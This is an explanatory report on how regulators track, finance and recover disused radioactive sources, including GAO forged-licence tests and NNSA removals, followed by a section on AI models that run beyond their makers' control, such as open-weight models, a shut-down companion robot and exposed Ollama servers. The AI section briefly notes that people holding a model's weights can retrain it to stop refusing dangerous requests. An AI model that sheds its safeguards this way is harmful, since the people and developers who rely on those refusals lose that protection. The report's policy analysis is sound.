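The Goiânia clinic stopped reporting on its caesium machine, and no authority noticed. Later rules are meant to prevent such lapses by requiring owners to plan for a source's removal before they receive it and by giving regulators a register to check. The rules differ in how weak a source must be to be exempt, and in 2026 the United States proposed relaxing several of its own.

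### A code without legal force

The IAEA's board approved the Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources, which covers Categories 1 to 3, in September 2003. Under the code, each state should have a law on radioactive sources, a regulator that can license, inspect and penalise owners, and a national register of at least Category 1 and 2 sources. Regulators should also make sure that arrangements exist for managing sources safely once they fall out of use, with money set aside "where appropriate".

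None of this is legally binding. The IAEA's board can approve guidance, but a government takes on a legal duty only by passing a law or joining a treaty. One treaty, the 1997 Joint Convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste, obliges its members to ensure that disused sealed sources are kept or disposed of safely, though it leaves the details to national law. States express support for the Code by writing to the IAEA's director general, and by the IAEA's count, 153 had done so as of August 2025.

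One of two supplements, the import and export guidance, was approved in 2004 and revised in 2011. It covers shipments of Category 1 and 2 sources. The exporting state should check that the recipient has a licence and notify the importing state before the source leaves. For Category 1 sources, it should also get the importing state's consent. Mexico's regulator would have learned from such a notice about the teletherapy unit that a Juárez hospital bought without authorisation in 1977.

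The guidance on disused sources followed in September 2017, and the IAEA published it in 2018. Under the guidance, states should have a national policy for these sources, with options for reuse, recycling, return to the supplier, storage and disposal. It had 75 commitments when the IAEA announced that Ghana had joined, about half as many as the Code. This is probably partly because the guidance is newer, but it is also harder to carry out. According to the National Academies, few countries have full access to a disposal site for such sources.

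NTI's 2020 review found an active register in only about 60 jurisdictions, well under half the number now committed to the Code. The review missed the American register, but even if it missed several others, many governments that wrote letters supporting the Code probably lack the register it calls for. NTI (2023) argues that countries should make protection a legal requirement.

### What European law requires before a source arrives

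The European Union adopted binding rules on high-activity sealed sources in 2003 and moved them into a wider radiation safety directive, 2013/59/Euratom, ten years later. Member states had until February 2018 to put it into national law. The directive classes a source as high-activity if its activity is at or above the D-value, so its rules for these sources cover the same three categories as the Code.

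Under the directive, an authority may not authorise a high-activity source until the applicant has made arrangements for when it is no longer used, such as a return agreement with the supplier or a place in a storage or disposal facility. The applicant must also provide a financial guarantee or something equivalent that covers the possibility of the firm going bankrupt or closing. The directive leaves the amount to each country.

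The manufacturer or supplier gives every source a unique number, engraved or stamped on the source where practicable and also marked on its container. The paperwork includes photographs of the source, the container and the equipment. A number and a photograph would have saved the searchers at Lilo a good deal of work.

The holder then keeps a record of each source and sends the authority a copy when it acquires the source, at intervals afterwards and when it passes the source on. It must check regularly that the source is still there and in good condition, and report a loss promptly. When use ends, it must return the source, transfer it to another authorised holder or send it to a storage or disposal facility "without undue delay". Member states must also have money available to recover orphan sources whose owners cannot be found.

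Brazil's rules already required the Goiânia clinic to report its move, and it didn't, so another reporting duty might have failed too. The European guarantee is different because the owner has to provide it while still needing the regulator's approval. The clinic's partners said they left the machine because money was short. A guarantee would have provided money for removing the machine, and the regulator could have used it without the partners' help.

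### Licences and the register in the United States

American law has two kinds of licence for radioactive sources. The regulation itself grants a general licence to users of suitable devices, so they don't have to apply, though some have to register. About 31,000 holders have generally licensed devices, most of which are weak items such as self-luminous exit signs. A specific licence requires an application and comes with conditions, renewals and inspections. There are about 19,300 specific licences, and nobody may buy a Category 1 or 2 source without one.

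The seller of a Category 1 or 2 source must verify the buyer's licence with the regulator or through a national verification system. The source is also recorded in the National Source Tracking System. The NRC rule that set up the system, *National Source Tracking of Sealed Sources*, requires manufacturers to give each source a unique serial number and licensees to report its manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly and disposal. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, they must report by the close of the next business day. Because both the sender and the recipient report, the NRC can see when a source has left one firm and not reached the other.

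However, the register records transactions, and an idle source has none. If a machine sits unused in a basement, the register gains no new information about it between yearly reconciliations.

It also starts at ten times the European threshold. NRC's *National Source Tracking System (NSTS)* lists 1 TBq for caesium-137 and 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60, compared with 0.1 and 0.03 in the EU. The gap between those thresholds is Category 3. Applying both to sources that people actually lost shows what the gap means:

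| Source | Activity ÷ D-value | High-activity in the EU? | On the US register? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goiânia teletherapy source | 509 | Yes | Yes |
| Lilo, soldier's jacket | 1.6 | Yes | No |
| Lilo, under the football pitch | 1.3 | Yes | No |
| Western Australian capsule | 0.2 | No | No |
| Prachin Buri gauge | 0.015 | No | No |

The weakest two sources would still have needed a licence in most countries, but neither system would have required the closer tracking. Lowering the thresholds enough to include them would also cover a very large number of ordinary gauges.

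Canada has a simpler way to monitor Category 3 sources. Licensees send the regulator a yearly inventory of all their sources instead of reporting each transaction. The inventories showed more than 57,000 Category 3 sources in 2019, while the NRC has no such count for the United States. The National Academies want the NRC to go further than Canada and phase Category 3 sources into the tracking system.

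### Who pays at the end

Most countries now require anyone buying a source to have an agreement that the supplier will take it back. These agreements usually don't fix a price, so the owner may be unable to afford the return.

The owner also has to document where the source was made, which may be difficult if the manufacturer has plants in several countries. A strong source needs a certified transport container. One recent American model costs $1.5 million, and leasing a container costs tens of thousands of dollars. A supplier's promise to take back a caesium source is worthless if the supplier closes first, which is quite possible over a few decades.

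A financial guarantee doesn't depend on the supplier staying in business. In the United States, few licensees hold enough sealed material to need one, and those that do can meet the requirement with a fixed $113,000. That is a little over half of the NRC's current estimate of the cost of disposing of a Category 2 quantity of caesium. Some states do more. Illinois requires guarantees for most sources. Texas limits storage of disused sources to two years and charges licensees a fee towards recovering abandoned ones. Florida puts 5% of its yearly licensing and inspection fees into a trust fund for the same purpose.

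Canadian licensees can meet their obligation through an insurance scheme run by the regulator. In 2020, premiums ranged from $25 to about $4,500 a year, depending on what disposal would cost. Fifteen years of premiums at the top rate would total $67,500, less than the removal of one strong source has cost in the United States, so the scheme works only if most licensees pay for their own disposal and only a few fail. But a small firm can pay a premium much more easily than a six-figure deposit.

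A cash deposit that is locked up until the source has gone gives the owner a reason to remove it promptly, because the owner earns no interest by waiting. An insured owner still saves money by delaying removal, so insurance probably needs a time limit like the one in Texas.

The NRC has been reluctant to add financial requirements. Its staff warned in 2016 that they could discourage beneficial uses of sources. In its May 2026 proposal, the NRC (2026) declines to tighten the thresholds for americium-241 and several other materials, noting that since 1988 it has not found a licensee holding them with too little money set aside. That is reassuring about licensees who must provide a guarantee, but it is little evidence about the many owners of sealed sources who don't have to.

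### A warning for someone with a screwdriver

Registers and guarantees don't help a person who has already found a source. The traditional radiation sign, three blades around a dot, means nothing to people who haven't learned it. In February 2007 the IAEA and the International Organization for Standardization introduced an additional symbol for Category 1 to 3 sources. It is a red triangle containing the old sign with waves coming out of it, a skull and crossbones, and a figure running away.

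The IAEA spent five years developing the symbol. Gallup tested designs on 1,650 people of different ages and education levels in 11 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Thailand and Ukraine. The aim was to find a picture that all of them would understand as "danger, stay away." The symbol belongs on the device close to the source, under the outer cover where possible, so that patients and staff don't see it but anyone taking the machine apart does.

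Interviews can show what people think a picture means, but not whether a man who has spent a day dismantling a machine for its lead would stop when he saw it. Older devices also lack the symbol unless somebody goes back and labels them, and a source as small as the one in the soldier's jacket at Lilo is separated from the label once its device is taken apart. The scrap collectors in Goiânia would probably have seen the warning as they worked, but the dealer who bought the parts might not have. Even so, a label is very cheap and keeps working after the owner has gone.

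### Buying a source with a forged licence

GAO has tested American licensing undercover in investigations dating from 2007, 2015 and 2022. GAO's *Nuclear Security* describes one test, in which investigators set up three fictitious companies, leased an empty unit for each and applied for Category 3 licences. The controls worked in two cases, but the third company got a licence and commitments from sellers to supply enough Category 3 material to add up to a Category 2 quantity.

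In the most recent test, which began in 2020, investigators bypassed the regulator. They created five shell companies with websites in four states and forged licences from images they found online. According to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), two vendors accepted the forgeries, sent invoices and shipped Category 3 material, which GAO refused on delivery. The NRC reports that a third order failed because the licence was recognised as a fake.

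Half a dozen attempts are too few to estimate how often a fraud would succeed, but they show that a seller could ship a Category 3 source on the basis of a document alone, without checking with the office that supposedly issued it. A source bought this way would be an orphan from the day it arrived, and no register would list it. However, a joint working group of the NRC and the states found no evidence that anyone hostile was trying to steal Category 3 sources, and most of the well-known orphan sources began with legitimate owners.

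The NRC agreed that vendors should verify Category 3 licences. It reminded licensees of the existing rules and began work on a new one. In March 2024 its commissioners announced that they could not reach a decision, so the draft rule was not approved. GAO had recorded no further action by March 2026. The NRC also agreed to consider making licences harder to forge. It postponed that work in favour of other computer upgrades, then planned to resume testing QR codes in summer 2026 and finish in early 2027.

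The delay stems from a disagreement about what counts as harm. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that prompt deaths and early radiation injuries remain its main concern in judging the harm from a dirty bomb, which uses explosives to scatter radioactive material. GAO wants the NRC to count economic damage as well, and relies on modelling by Sandia National Laboratories. Sandia estimated that a dirty bomb in lower Manhattan would cost $30 billion with a Category 1 source and $24 billion with a Category 3 source, although the Category 3 source released over 90% less radioactivity.

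The National Academies could not check those figures because the assumptions behind them are not public. They still accepted the general point, partly because the small release in Seattle was very expensive. If the cost of contamination matters, the D-value is the wrong threshold.

### Have losses fallen?

The NRC's 2013 security rule, Part 37, provides the best before-and-after evidence. It introduced background checks, alarms and plans with local police for Category 1 and 2 sources. According to the National Academies, thefts fell afterwards. Thieves took six Category 2 sources in roughly the five years to 2018. Owners or police recovered five, and the other decayed below the Category 2 threshold.

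With only six thefts, it is hard to tell whether the rule made a difference. Suppose there had been 12 in the previous five years. The difference between two such counts varies by about √(12 + 6), or 4.2, through chance alone, so a drop of six would be only 1.4 times that variation. The rule might have halved the thefts, but the drop could also be due to chance.

Part 37 is also aimed at preventing theft, but most sources go missing in other ways. Between 1992 and 2019, states reported to the IAEA roughly 8 sources a year as stolen or obtained for trafficking or malicious use, and about 80 a year that seem to have been simple losses or similar incidents.

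Worldwide totals can't show whether the Code has helped, because better detection and reporting raise the count even if control improves. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA still sees a "persistent problem" with unauthorised disposal in some countries because contaminated metal keeps turning up at recycling plants. Serious accidents with orphan and industrial sources became rarer between the 1980s and the 2000s, but much of that period came before the Code.

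Comparing the EU with the United States would be a more useful test, because the EU applies its strictest rules to Category 3 sources and the United States doesn't. The comparison would need loss figures collected the same way in both places, which voluntary reports to the IAEA can't provide.

The evidence for registers is more direct. The compulsory American register recorded strong sources that the voluntary database had missed, and the NRC says the register has made inspections and investigations easier. This doesn't prove that fewer sources go missing, but a regulator is unlikely to be able to look for a source it doesn't know exists.

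### What compliance costs, and what the United States wants to drop

Keeping the register up to date takes little work. PolicyRisk's summary of an official notice, *Government Asks*, puts the total at 2,181 hours a year for 17,825 reports from 977 respondents. That is about seven minutes per report and a little over two hours per respondent.

Security is more expensive. In April 2026 the NRC proposed cutting back Part 37, in response to an executive order of May 2025 that told it to revise all its regulations. NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) estimates what the duties cost about 960 licensees. Spread evenly, the main ones come to:

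| Duty | Cost per licensee per year | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly security training | about $10,500 | Every three years |
| Weekly check that Category 2 sources are present | $4,581 | Abolish |
| Repeat background checks every ten years | about $560 | Abolish |
| Yearly coordination with local police | $176 | Every three years |
| Yearly maintenance and testing of alarms | $176 | Abolish |

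For a large manufacturer these are small sums, but a community hospital with one irradiator might notice them. The NRC puts the total saving at $111.7 million over ten years, not much more than the bill for the single building in Seattle. (The 2013 rule would not have prevented that accident, which happened while contractors were removing the source.)

Some of the burden looks unnecessary. No repeat background check since 2013 has led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. The rule for germanium-68, which hospitals use to produce a tracer for cancer scans, is a clearer example. The NRC's table of materials omits germanium, so a strict default requires a hospital with slightly more than 1 millicurie of it in unsealed form to guarantee $1,125,000. Germanium-68 has a half-life of about nine months, so only 1% is left after five years. The NRC's medical advisers concluded in 2015 that the requirement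 was keeping a promising scan from patients. The May 2026 proposal would raise the threshold a hundredfold.

The case for dropping the weekly check is weaker. The $4,581 estimate assumes that a facility manager spends an hour on it every week, but the NRC has no data on who does the checks, and a technician might need only a few minutes to look at a seal or a storeroom. The NRC argues that crews handle many Category 2 sources, such as radiography devices, every day and would notice if one were gone. That is true of sources in use, but nobody handles disused ones, and the weekly check may be the only time anyone looks at them.

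Without it, the next scheduled check could be up to six months away, since most specific licences require an inventory twice a year. Licensees would still need a way to detect an intruder, but the same proposal would end compulsory alarm testing on the grounds that faults show up in normal operation. An alarm in a locked room that nobody enters gets little normal use, so a fault there could go unnoticed.

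The May proposal would also let general licensees keep unused devices for three years instead of two. The NRC says that collecting bids, signing a contract and completing disposal can take more than two years. Among 1,000 devices still under control after two years, the extra year would produce 50 more orphans at the invented loss rate of 5% a year, or 5 more at 0.5%. The proposal would also let owners check devices on standby every six months instead of every three.

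Another part of the May proposal would create a new kind of general licence for portable gauges, more fixed gauges and some medical uses. Small firms would gain most from it. A user would register, pay a lower fee and certify that it understood the rules, and inspections would stay the same. That seems reasonable for a two-person surveying company, as long as the regulator notices when the company stops answering its letters.

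The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rules. A September timeline from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) gave 31 March 2027 for both proposals.

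## How are unwanted and lost sources recovered or replaced?

The search for a lost source usually starts with records and interviews, because a detector is of little use until searchers know roughly where to look. Most of the sources that recovery programmes collect are in storerooms rather than lost, and the difficulty is finding a certified container and a site that will accept them.

### Asking before searching

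In its safety guide on regaining control of orphan sources, the IAEA recommends searching records before sending out teams with detectors. Investigators compare licences, customs logs and delivery lists with the current register. A firm that once sent a source to the national waste store but isn't on the register may have others. Inspectors can also ask a radiography company to name its competitors, then visit any without a licence.

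The guide also advises interviewing the first people in a country to work with radioactive material before they die. Workers who know about a dumped source may need a promise of anonymity or immunity. Public appeals for unregistered sources work better if owners who come forward don't have to pay licence fees.

Interviews can lead searchers to a lost source quickly. At Yanango in Peru in 1999, a radiographer developed his films, found them all blank and realised that his source was missing. Searchers visited everyone who had been on the site that day, starting with those who had worked nearest the source's container, and detected it at a welder's house.

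Without a lead, a search is expensive and often fails. After finding four of its missing generator cores, Georgia asked the IAEA to help it search from the air. The budget did not cover the whole area Georgia had chosen, so a French team with a detector on a Georgian helicopter concentrated on the more populated parts. In 81 hours they covered 1,200 square kilometres, less than 2% of the country, and found one caesium source of about 100 million becquerels, a thousandth of the D-value. The two cores that later injured the woodcutters near Lia were in a forest. In June 2002 teams searched on foot, on horseback and in vehicles for the last two cores but did not find them.

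When a source stays missing, searchers eventually have to decide whether to give up. In May 2000 a British maker of polyester wadding reported an americium source missing, seven months after selling a scrap company the machine that contained it. Investigators concluded that a furnace had probably melted the source and that the risk was very low, so they stopped looking. In India, a thief dumped an oil-well source in a river, and searchers kept looking until they found it. They knew roughly where it was, the public could reach the place, and the source had a half-life of about 450 years.

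### From a storeroom to a disposal site

Once a team finds a source, it moves back, measures the dose rate, checks for contamination and keeps other people away. A serial number or the shape of the device may identify the source. The IAEA's catalogue, which had more than 20,000 entries in 2010, can help with this, but the agency grants access only case by case and with the agreement of the government concerned. The team then needs temporary shielding, such as the concrete-filled pipe in Goiânia or the lead container at Lia. Somebody also has to guard the source, but there is little practical guidance on security during a recovery, as Harris, Petoskey and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory point out.

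Transport is often the next obstacle. A strong source needs a certified Type B container, which is built to survive a severe accident. The owner also needs a certificate for the capsule that shows which containers may carry it. According to the National Academies, NNSA has developed two new container models and given the IAEA one container of the lighter model for removals around the world. The IAEA can use that container for only one removal at a time.

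Countries without nuclear power usually keep disused sources on the owner's premises or in a central store until they have a disposal site, which may take decades. The IAEA has been working with Ghana and Malaysia on a cheaper way to dispose of them, in a narrow borehole typically about 100 metres deep.

Even the United States had no licensed disposal site for its strongest caesium sources in 2021. It had a suitable repository for americium, but the permit covers only material from American defence programmes. NNSA estimated that this restriction excluded about 39,000 sources containing imported americium. The disused ones would have taken up only about 0.003% of the available space.

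### What the American programme has collected

The Off-Site Source Recovery Program, which NNSA funds, has collected disused American-made sources since 1997. By the end of 2017, it had collected nearly 40,000 from 1,400 US sites and 25 other countries (Aftergood, 2017, *Recovering Radioactive Nuclear Sources*). The program now puts the total at more than 48,000, from 1,770 sites in the United States and 29 other countries.

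That works out to about 2,000 sources a year up to 2017 and fewer than 1,200 a year since. The newer ones are stronger on average, though, so the programme has not slowed as much as the count suggests. Hirsch (2025), in *Office of Radiological Security*, breaks down the total up to March 2025 by material. Dividing the activity by the D-value, which is 0.06 TBq for americium, gives a rough measure of how dangerous each group was:

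| Material | Sources | Activity (TBq) | Activity ÷ D-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americium-241 | 28,614 | 690 | 11,000 |
| Cobalt-60 | 6,897 | 13,100 | 436,000 |
| Caesium-137 | 5,762 | 19,700 | 197,000 |
| Strontium-90 | 314 | 26,100 | 26,000 |

Americium accounts for 59% of the sources collected but less than 2% of the danger in this table. Cobalt and caesium account for nearly all the rest. Much of the cobalt would have decayed within a few decades anyway, so collecting the 5,762 caesium sources may be the programme's most valuable long-term result.

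The total counts sources that owners volunteered for collection, not orphans, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have become orphans. Collection is free, but registering a source doesn't guarantee that it will be collected. The programme ranks sources by material, activity and condition, and NNSA's *Making America safer* (2026) reports that each removal takes months to years of planning.

The IAEA runs a similar effort for countries that can't manage alone. Between 2014 and 2019 it helped about 20 countries recover more than 4,200 disused sources and pack them for storage. It also helped remove 155 strong teletherapy sources from 12 countries.

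### Guatemala's cobalt

In May 2026 a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory removed the cobalt-60 part of a disused American teletherapy machine from a site in Guatemala. NNSA (2026) reports that the team packed the source in a Type B container and that the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency took it to secure storage in the United States. Guatemala's energy ministry and its national radioactive waste centre helped with local transport, logistics and guards.

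NNSA did not announce the cost or how the two countries divided it. Since American agencies handled packaging and international transport, American taxpayers probably paid most of it. NNSA said the purpose was to keep the cobalt out of a dirty bomb. Guatemala got rid of a hazard that would have been expensive to remove without help.

Removing a retired source can take years. A public cancer hospital in Guatemala City retired cobalt machines in 2012, 2014 and 2019. In 2021 the National Academies reported that three cobalt sources were still in storage at a Guatemalan hospital, presumably this one. Ruiz, Gay and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons Learned From an Epic Transformation of a Radiation Oncology Department*, report that the US Air Force later flew two of the hospital's sources to Los Alamos. The third could not go to the United States because it was made in France, so the plan was to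 send it to Guatemala's national store. Ruiz and colleagues advise hospitals to start planning for disposal on the first day of a modernisation project.

Armenia shared the cost of giving up its last cobalt-60 source in early 2026. The NNSA provided expertise and secure transport, while Armenia paid for dismantling, packaging, cranes, guards and the machines that replaced the source (NNSA, 2026).

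### Machines that can be switched off

Replacing a radioactive source with an electrical machine removes the risk of an orphaned source. An X-ray machine emits radiation only while it is running, so if a hospital abandons one, it leaves no lasting source of radiation for a scrap dealer to pick up.

Blood banks have been the easiest place to start replacing radioactive sources. They irradiate some blood before transfusion so that the donor's cells don't attack the patient's body. Many have used caesium chloride for this, but X-rays do the same job. According to the National Academies, the National Nuclear Security Administration began offering in 2014 to remove American owners' caesium irradiators for free and pay half the price of an X-ray replacement.

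By July 2025 the offer had eliminated 373 blood irradiators and 273 research irradiators, according to Hirsch. In February 2026 NNSA reported that 94% of US caesium blood irradiators were gone or under contract for removal. Congress wants the rest replaced by the end of 2027, though owners can still refuse. South Carolina became the 13th state or territory without high-risk caesium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Last of Cs-137 irradiators removed from South Carolina* (2026). Switzerland cleared its caesium blood irradiators in 2024, and NNSA removed Lebanon's last one in 2026 (NNSA, 2026).

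Research irradiators have been eliminated more slowly. Hirsch reports that 61% have been eliminated or are under contract, which implies that the country had at least 450. In 2015, officials had identified only about 330 as potentially eligible. The definition of "eligible" may explain some of the difference, but the government may also have underestimated the total.

Replacement can backfire if nobody takes the old source away. The National Academies cite anecdotal evidence that owners properly dispose of only a fraction of the sources they replace and keep the rest in storage. If a hospital buys an X-ray machine and leaves its caesium source in the basement, the source becomes disused and staff no longer see it every day. The American offer avoids this by covering both the new machine and the removal of the old one.

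### When the power fails

Cancer treatment is harder to convert. Rich countries have largely replaced cobalt machines with linear accelerators, or linacs, which use electricity to speed up electrons and produce a beam of X-rays. A linac can target a tumour more precisely, but it needs steady power, trained staff and regular maintenance. A cobalt machine is simpler, and its source keeps giving off radiation during a power cut.

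For a hospital with frequent power outages, losing a cobalt machine could mean turning cancer patients away. Black Lion Hospital in Addis Ababa received a linear accelerator (linac) in 2018 but was still not treating patients with it when the National Academies prepared their 2021 report. Scientific American's *Radioactive Material Is Basically Everywhere and That's a Problem* attributes the delay to outages and a shortage of trained people. One international group has designed a cheaper, sturdier linac for such places but was still looking for money to build a prototype when the magazine interviewed its members.

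Guatemala's experience supports both sides. Ruiz and colleagues report that when one of the hospital's early linacs broke down, it stayed out of service for months at a time because the manufacturer had no engineers nearby. The hospital retired it after less than eight years. A newer linac stopped because of faults in its power supply, transformers and cooling system, and once after a lightning strike. But it cut treatment times from up to 48 minutes with cobalt to as little as eight. The service contract for the hospital's two newest linacs requires them to be available more than 95% of the time, and in 2025 they narrowly met that target.

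A cobalt machine also needs upkeep. Treatment slows as the cobalt decays, and by 2015 the hospital's last working cobalt machine needed about 35 minutes per patient. Each time the source is replaced, the hospital also has to dispose of the old one. A linac is probably the better choice where a hospital can get a service contract and backup power. Elsewhere, a cobalt machine may be safer, at least for patients, than a linac that doesn't work, if the return of its source is already paid for.

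### Is removal worth the money?

Estimates of the cost of removing a strong radioactive source in the United States range from $100,000 to $500,000, with the higher figures for caesium irradiators. The National Academies estimate that disposing of one irradiator costs about $300,000, and Hirsch values the whole free service at $500,000 per device.

Accidents cost far more than removals. The clean-up in Goiânia took three years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Melting a source in an American steelworks can cost as much as $30 million. The caesium release in Seattle cost more than $100 million, enough for 200 removals at Hirsch's figure.

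The Seattle release happened during a planned removal. The irradiator held 107 TBq, and the contractors released only about one part in 2,900 of it. Investigators pointed to poor training and confusion about responsibilities, and NNSA now requires a hazard analysis before every recovery. NNSA had removed 800 devices by the end of 2025, so the Seattle bill averages about $125,000 per device removed.

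An accident also has to be likely enough to justify the expense. If removal costs $500,000 and prevents a $100 million accident, it pays for itself when the chance of that accident is above

$500,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.5%

American owners lose about one sealed source in 8,000 each year. Over 40 years, a source has roughly a 0.5% chance of being lost, but few losses cost close to $100 million. For a well-guarded source, accident costs alone probably don't justify the price of removal. But NNSA is mainly worried about dirty bombs. If an attack on Manhattan would cost $30 billion, as Sandia estimated, the break-even chance drops to one in 60,000. The case for removal is also much stronger when the owner is about to close.

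### Does free collection reward the wrong owners?

Owners get the same free collection whether or not they saved for disposal. The NRC and the National Academies both note concerns that owners may come to rely on the government. An NRC advisory subcommittee included costs that fall on taxpayers instead of licensees in its list of problems that new rules should address. The X-ray offer goes further, since it pays half the price of new equipment even for hospitals that could afford the full price, but gives nothing to a blood bank that chose X-rays from the start.

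However, refusing to collect a source from an owner who can't or won't pay would leave the neighbours at risk too. Some owners received their sources as donations and never planned for the bill. A large bill also gives owners a reason not to report a source, which is the same problem the IAEA tries to avoid by offering immunity and waiving fees.

The objection is strongest for sources that nobody has bought yet. A government could collect existing sources for free but require a financial guarantee from every new buyer, who would then gain little by waiting for a free collection. It could also share disposal costs with owners, as a second American programme does for sources that commercial sites can accept. That programme has disposed of more than 30,000 sources since 2007. The owner's share has to be small enough that leaving the source in storage isn't cheaper.

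The published totals don't show how many owners would have paid for disposal themselves, so how much public money was wasted is unknown. The remaining 6% of caesium blood irradiators could offer a small test. If NNSA keeps paying after 2027, the owners who waited will have lost nothing.

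## What happens to AI models on devices their makers no longer control?

A caesium source keeps emitting radiation whether or not its manufacturer still exists. An AI model may stop working when its maker's servers close, or it may run for years on a computer the maker doesn't know about, depending mostly on where the model runs and who has a copy.

A model consists largely of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer sets by training the model on data. A program uses the weights to turn an input, such as a question or a photo, into an output. Anyone with the weights, the right software and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

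### What the maker can still do after release

Most chatbots are hosted, meaning that the provider keeps the weights in its own data centre and users send their questions over the internet. The provider can monitor the traffic, replace the model overnight and close accounts. If the provider goes bankrupt, the service ends unless a buyer keeps paying for the servers.

Some home devices, including many talking toys, do much of their computing on the provider's servers. While such a device is online, its maker has almost as much control as the provider of a hosted chatbot. If the servers shut down, the customer still has the hardware, but it may do very little.

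Edge-deployed AI runs on a local device, such as a phone, a vehicle or a private server. Models that run there with no outside connection are often open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. The developer can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it.

| | Hosted model | Device that needs the maker's servers | Model wholly on local hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | Yes | Yes, for whatever passes through the servers | No, unless the owner sends data |
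| Update | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, while the device is online | Only if the owner installs the update |
| Restrict or cut off a user | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Switch off | Yes | Mostly | No |
| If the maker fails | The service stops | The device loses features or stops | Copies keep working, without fixes |

Real products mix these arrangements. A phone can run a model locally and still receive a new one with each system update, so the phone's maker has some control until it stops supporting that phone. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in August, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models, had open weights. A hosting company can ban a user for abuse, but the user can then download the same model and run it elsewhere.

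### A robot that stopped and an implant that stayed

Moxie was a $799 companion robot for children, made by the Californian company Embodied. The language model it used for conversation ran on remote servers. In December 2024, Embodied told customers that a funding round had fallen through, that it was closing, and that their robots would stop working.

Embodied then provided software that let owners run a replacement server on their own computers. The robot needed one last update from the company before it could use that server, and its conversations still relied on a language model hosted by OpenAI. Owners with the technical skill to set this up now depended on OpenAI, a company much more likely to last than Embodied.

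This was a safe way to fail for everyone except the owners. The bankrupt company left no AI running in people's homes, much as an abandoned X-ray machine gives off no radiation. The owners lost an expensive robot, and some had to explain the shutdown to a child who had grown attached to it.

The Argus II retinal implant outlasted its maker's support. It gave some people with a hereditary form of blindness a rough sense of light and shapes. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which passed signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received one. Its American manufacturer, Second Sight, stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020 when it nearly ran out of money.

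The implants kept working, but repairs and spare parts became hard to get. When one Dutch user broke his processor, the company could no longer help him, so he found a replacement through other patients and doctors. An implant that has stopped working can also complicate an MRI scan, and removing it requires more surgery.

The Argus II case is relevant to AI because it shows that people may go on depending on a device long after its maker has stopped supporting it, especially if they can't easily replace it. The comparison is limited, because the implant did not run a model that could act on its own, and the people at risk from the loss of support were its users.

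### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

Weights are easy to copy. The space they take up in bytes is

size = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. Amazon Ergo, a large American open-weight model released in December 2026, has about 1.1 trillion weights. At 4 bits each, it would take up about 550 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary external drive, although running it requires a powerful server.

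Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A developer who regrets a release can take down its own download page, but existing copies still work offline and can be copied again, and nobody has a full list of who holds them.

A recall of an AI model would have to be nearly complete to work. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 people have a copy and each has a 99% chance of deleting it when asked. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. On average, ten copies would survive, and any one of them could be copied to replace the other 990 within days. By contrast, recovering 990 of 1,000 strontium generators would permanently remove 99% of the strontium.

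Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that people can also weaken these refusals by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. Licences are also hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

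According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, a developer that keeps its model's weights private can monitor for misuse, fix flaws in its safeguards as they are found, choose its users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, AISI writes, these options are "lost permanently". The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI also accepts that developers will struggle to monitor open-weight models, and encourages them to do more before release.

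### What owners gain

Providers can't change or retire a model that people already hold. This prevents a recall, but it also protects owners from a failed or unreliable vendor, and AISI lists it as a benefit. A local version of Moxie's language model would have kept working after Embodied closed.

Local models also protect privacy, since medical notes or family conversations never have to leave the building. They can work without a network. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has been building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

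Skilled owners can also repair and adapt an open-weight model by training it further, but they could not rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none came with everything needed to reproduce the training data.

Owners who don't depend on a vendor have to do the vendor's work themselves. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, and 24% named maintenance and updates. A hospital with its own computing staff can probably handle this work, but a household with an old talking toy probably can't.

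### Counting the servers that anyone can reach

Internet scans give some idea of how well people look after local models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

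Over 293 days the researchers recorded 7.23 million sightings of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. The Hacker News (2026) reported the results in January and put China's share at a little over 30%. The hosts differed greatly in how often they appeared:

| Group | Share of hosts | Share of sightings |
|---|---|---|
| Seen exactly once | 36% | Less than 1% |
| Seen more than 100 times | 13% (about 23,000) | Nearly 76% |

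The headline figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers were open at any one time. A server that somebody ran for an afternoon to try Ollama counts the same as one that ran all year. Home internet addresses also change, so the scan may have counted some computers more than once. The 23,000 persistent hosts are a better estimate of how many servers stay open long term.

The owner of an exposed server may still use it every day and just have the wrong setting, so exposure doesn't prove that a server has been abandoned. The average number of models on a host rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, which suggests that many owners were still adding models. A scan also misses every neglected model on a computer that doesn't answer outside requests, so it can't give a total for local AI either.

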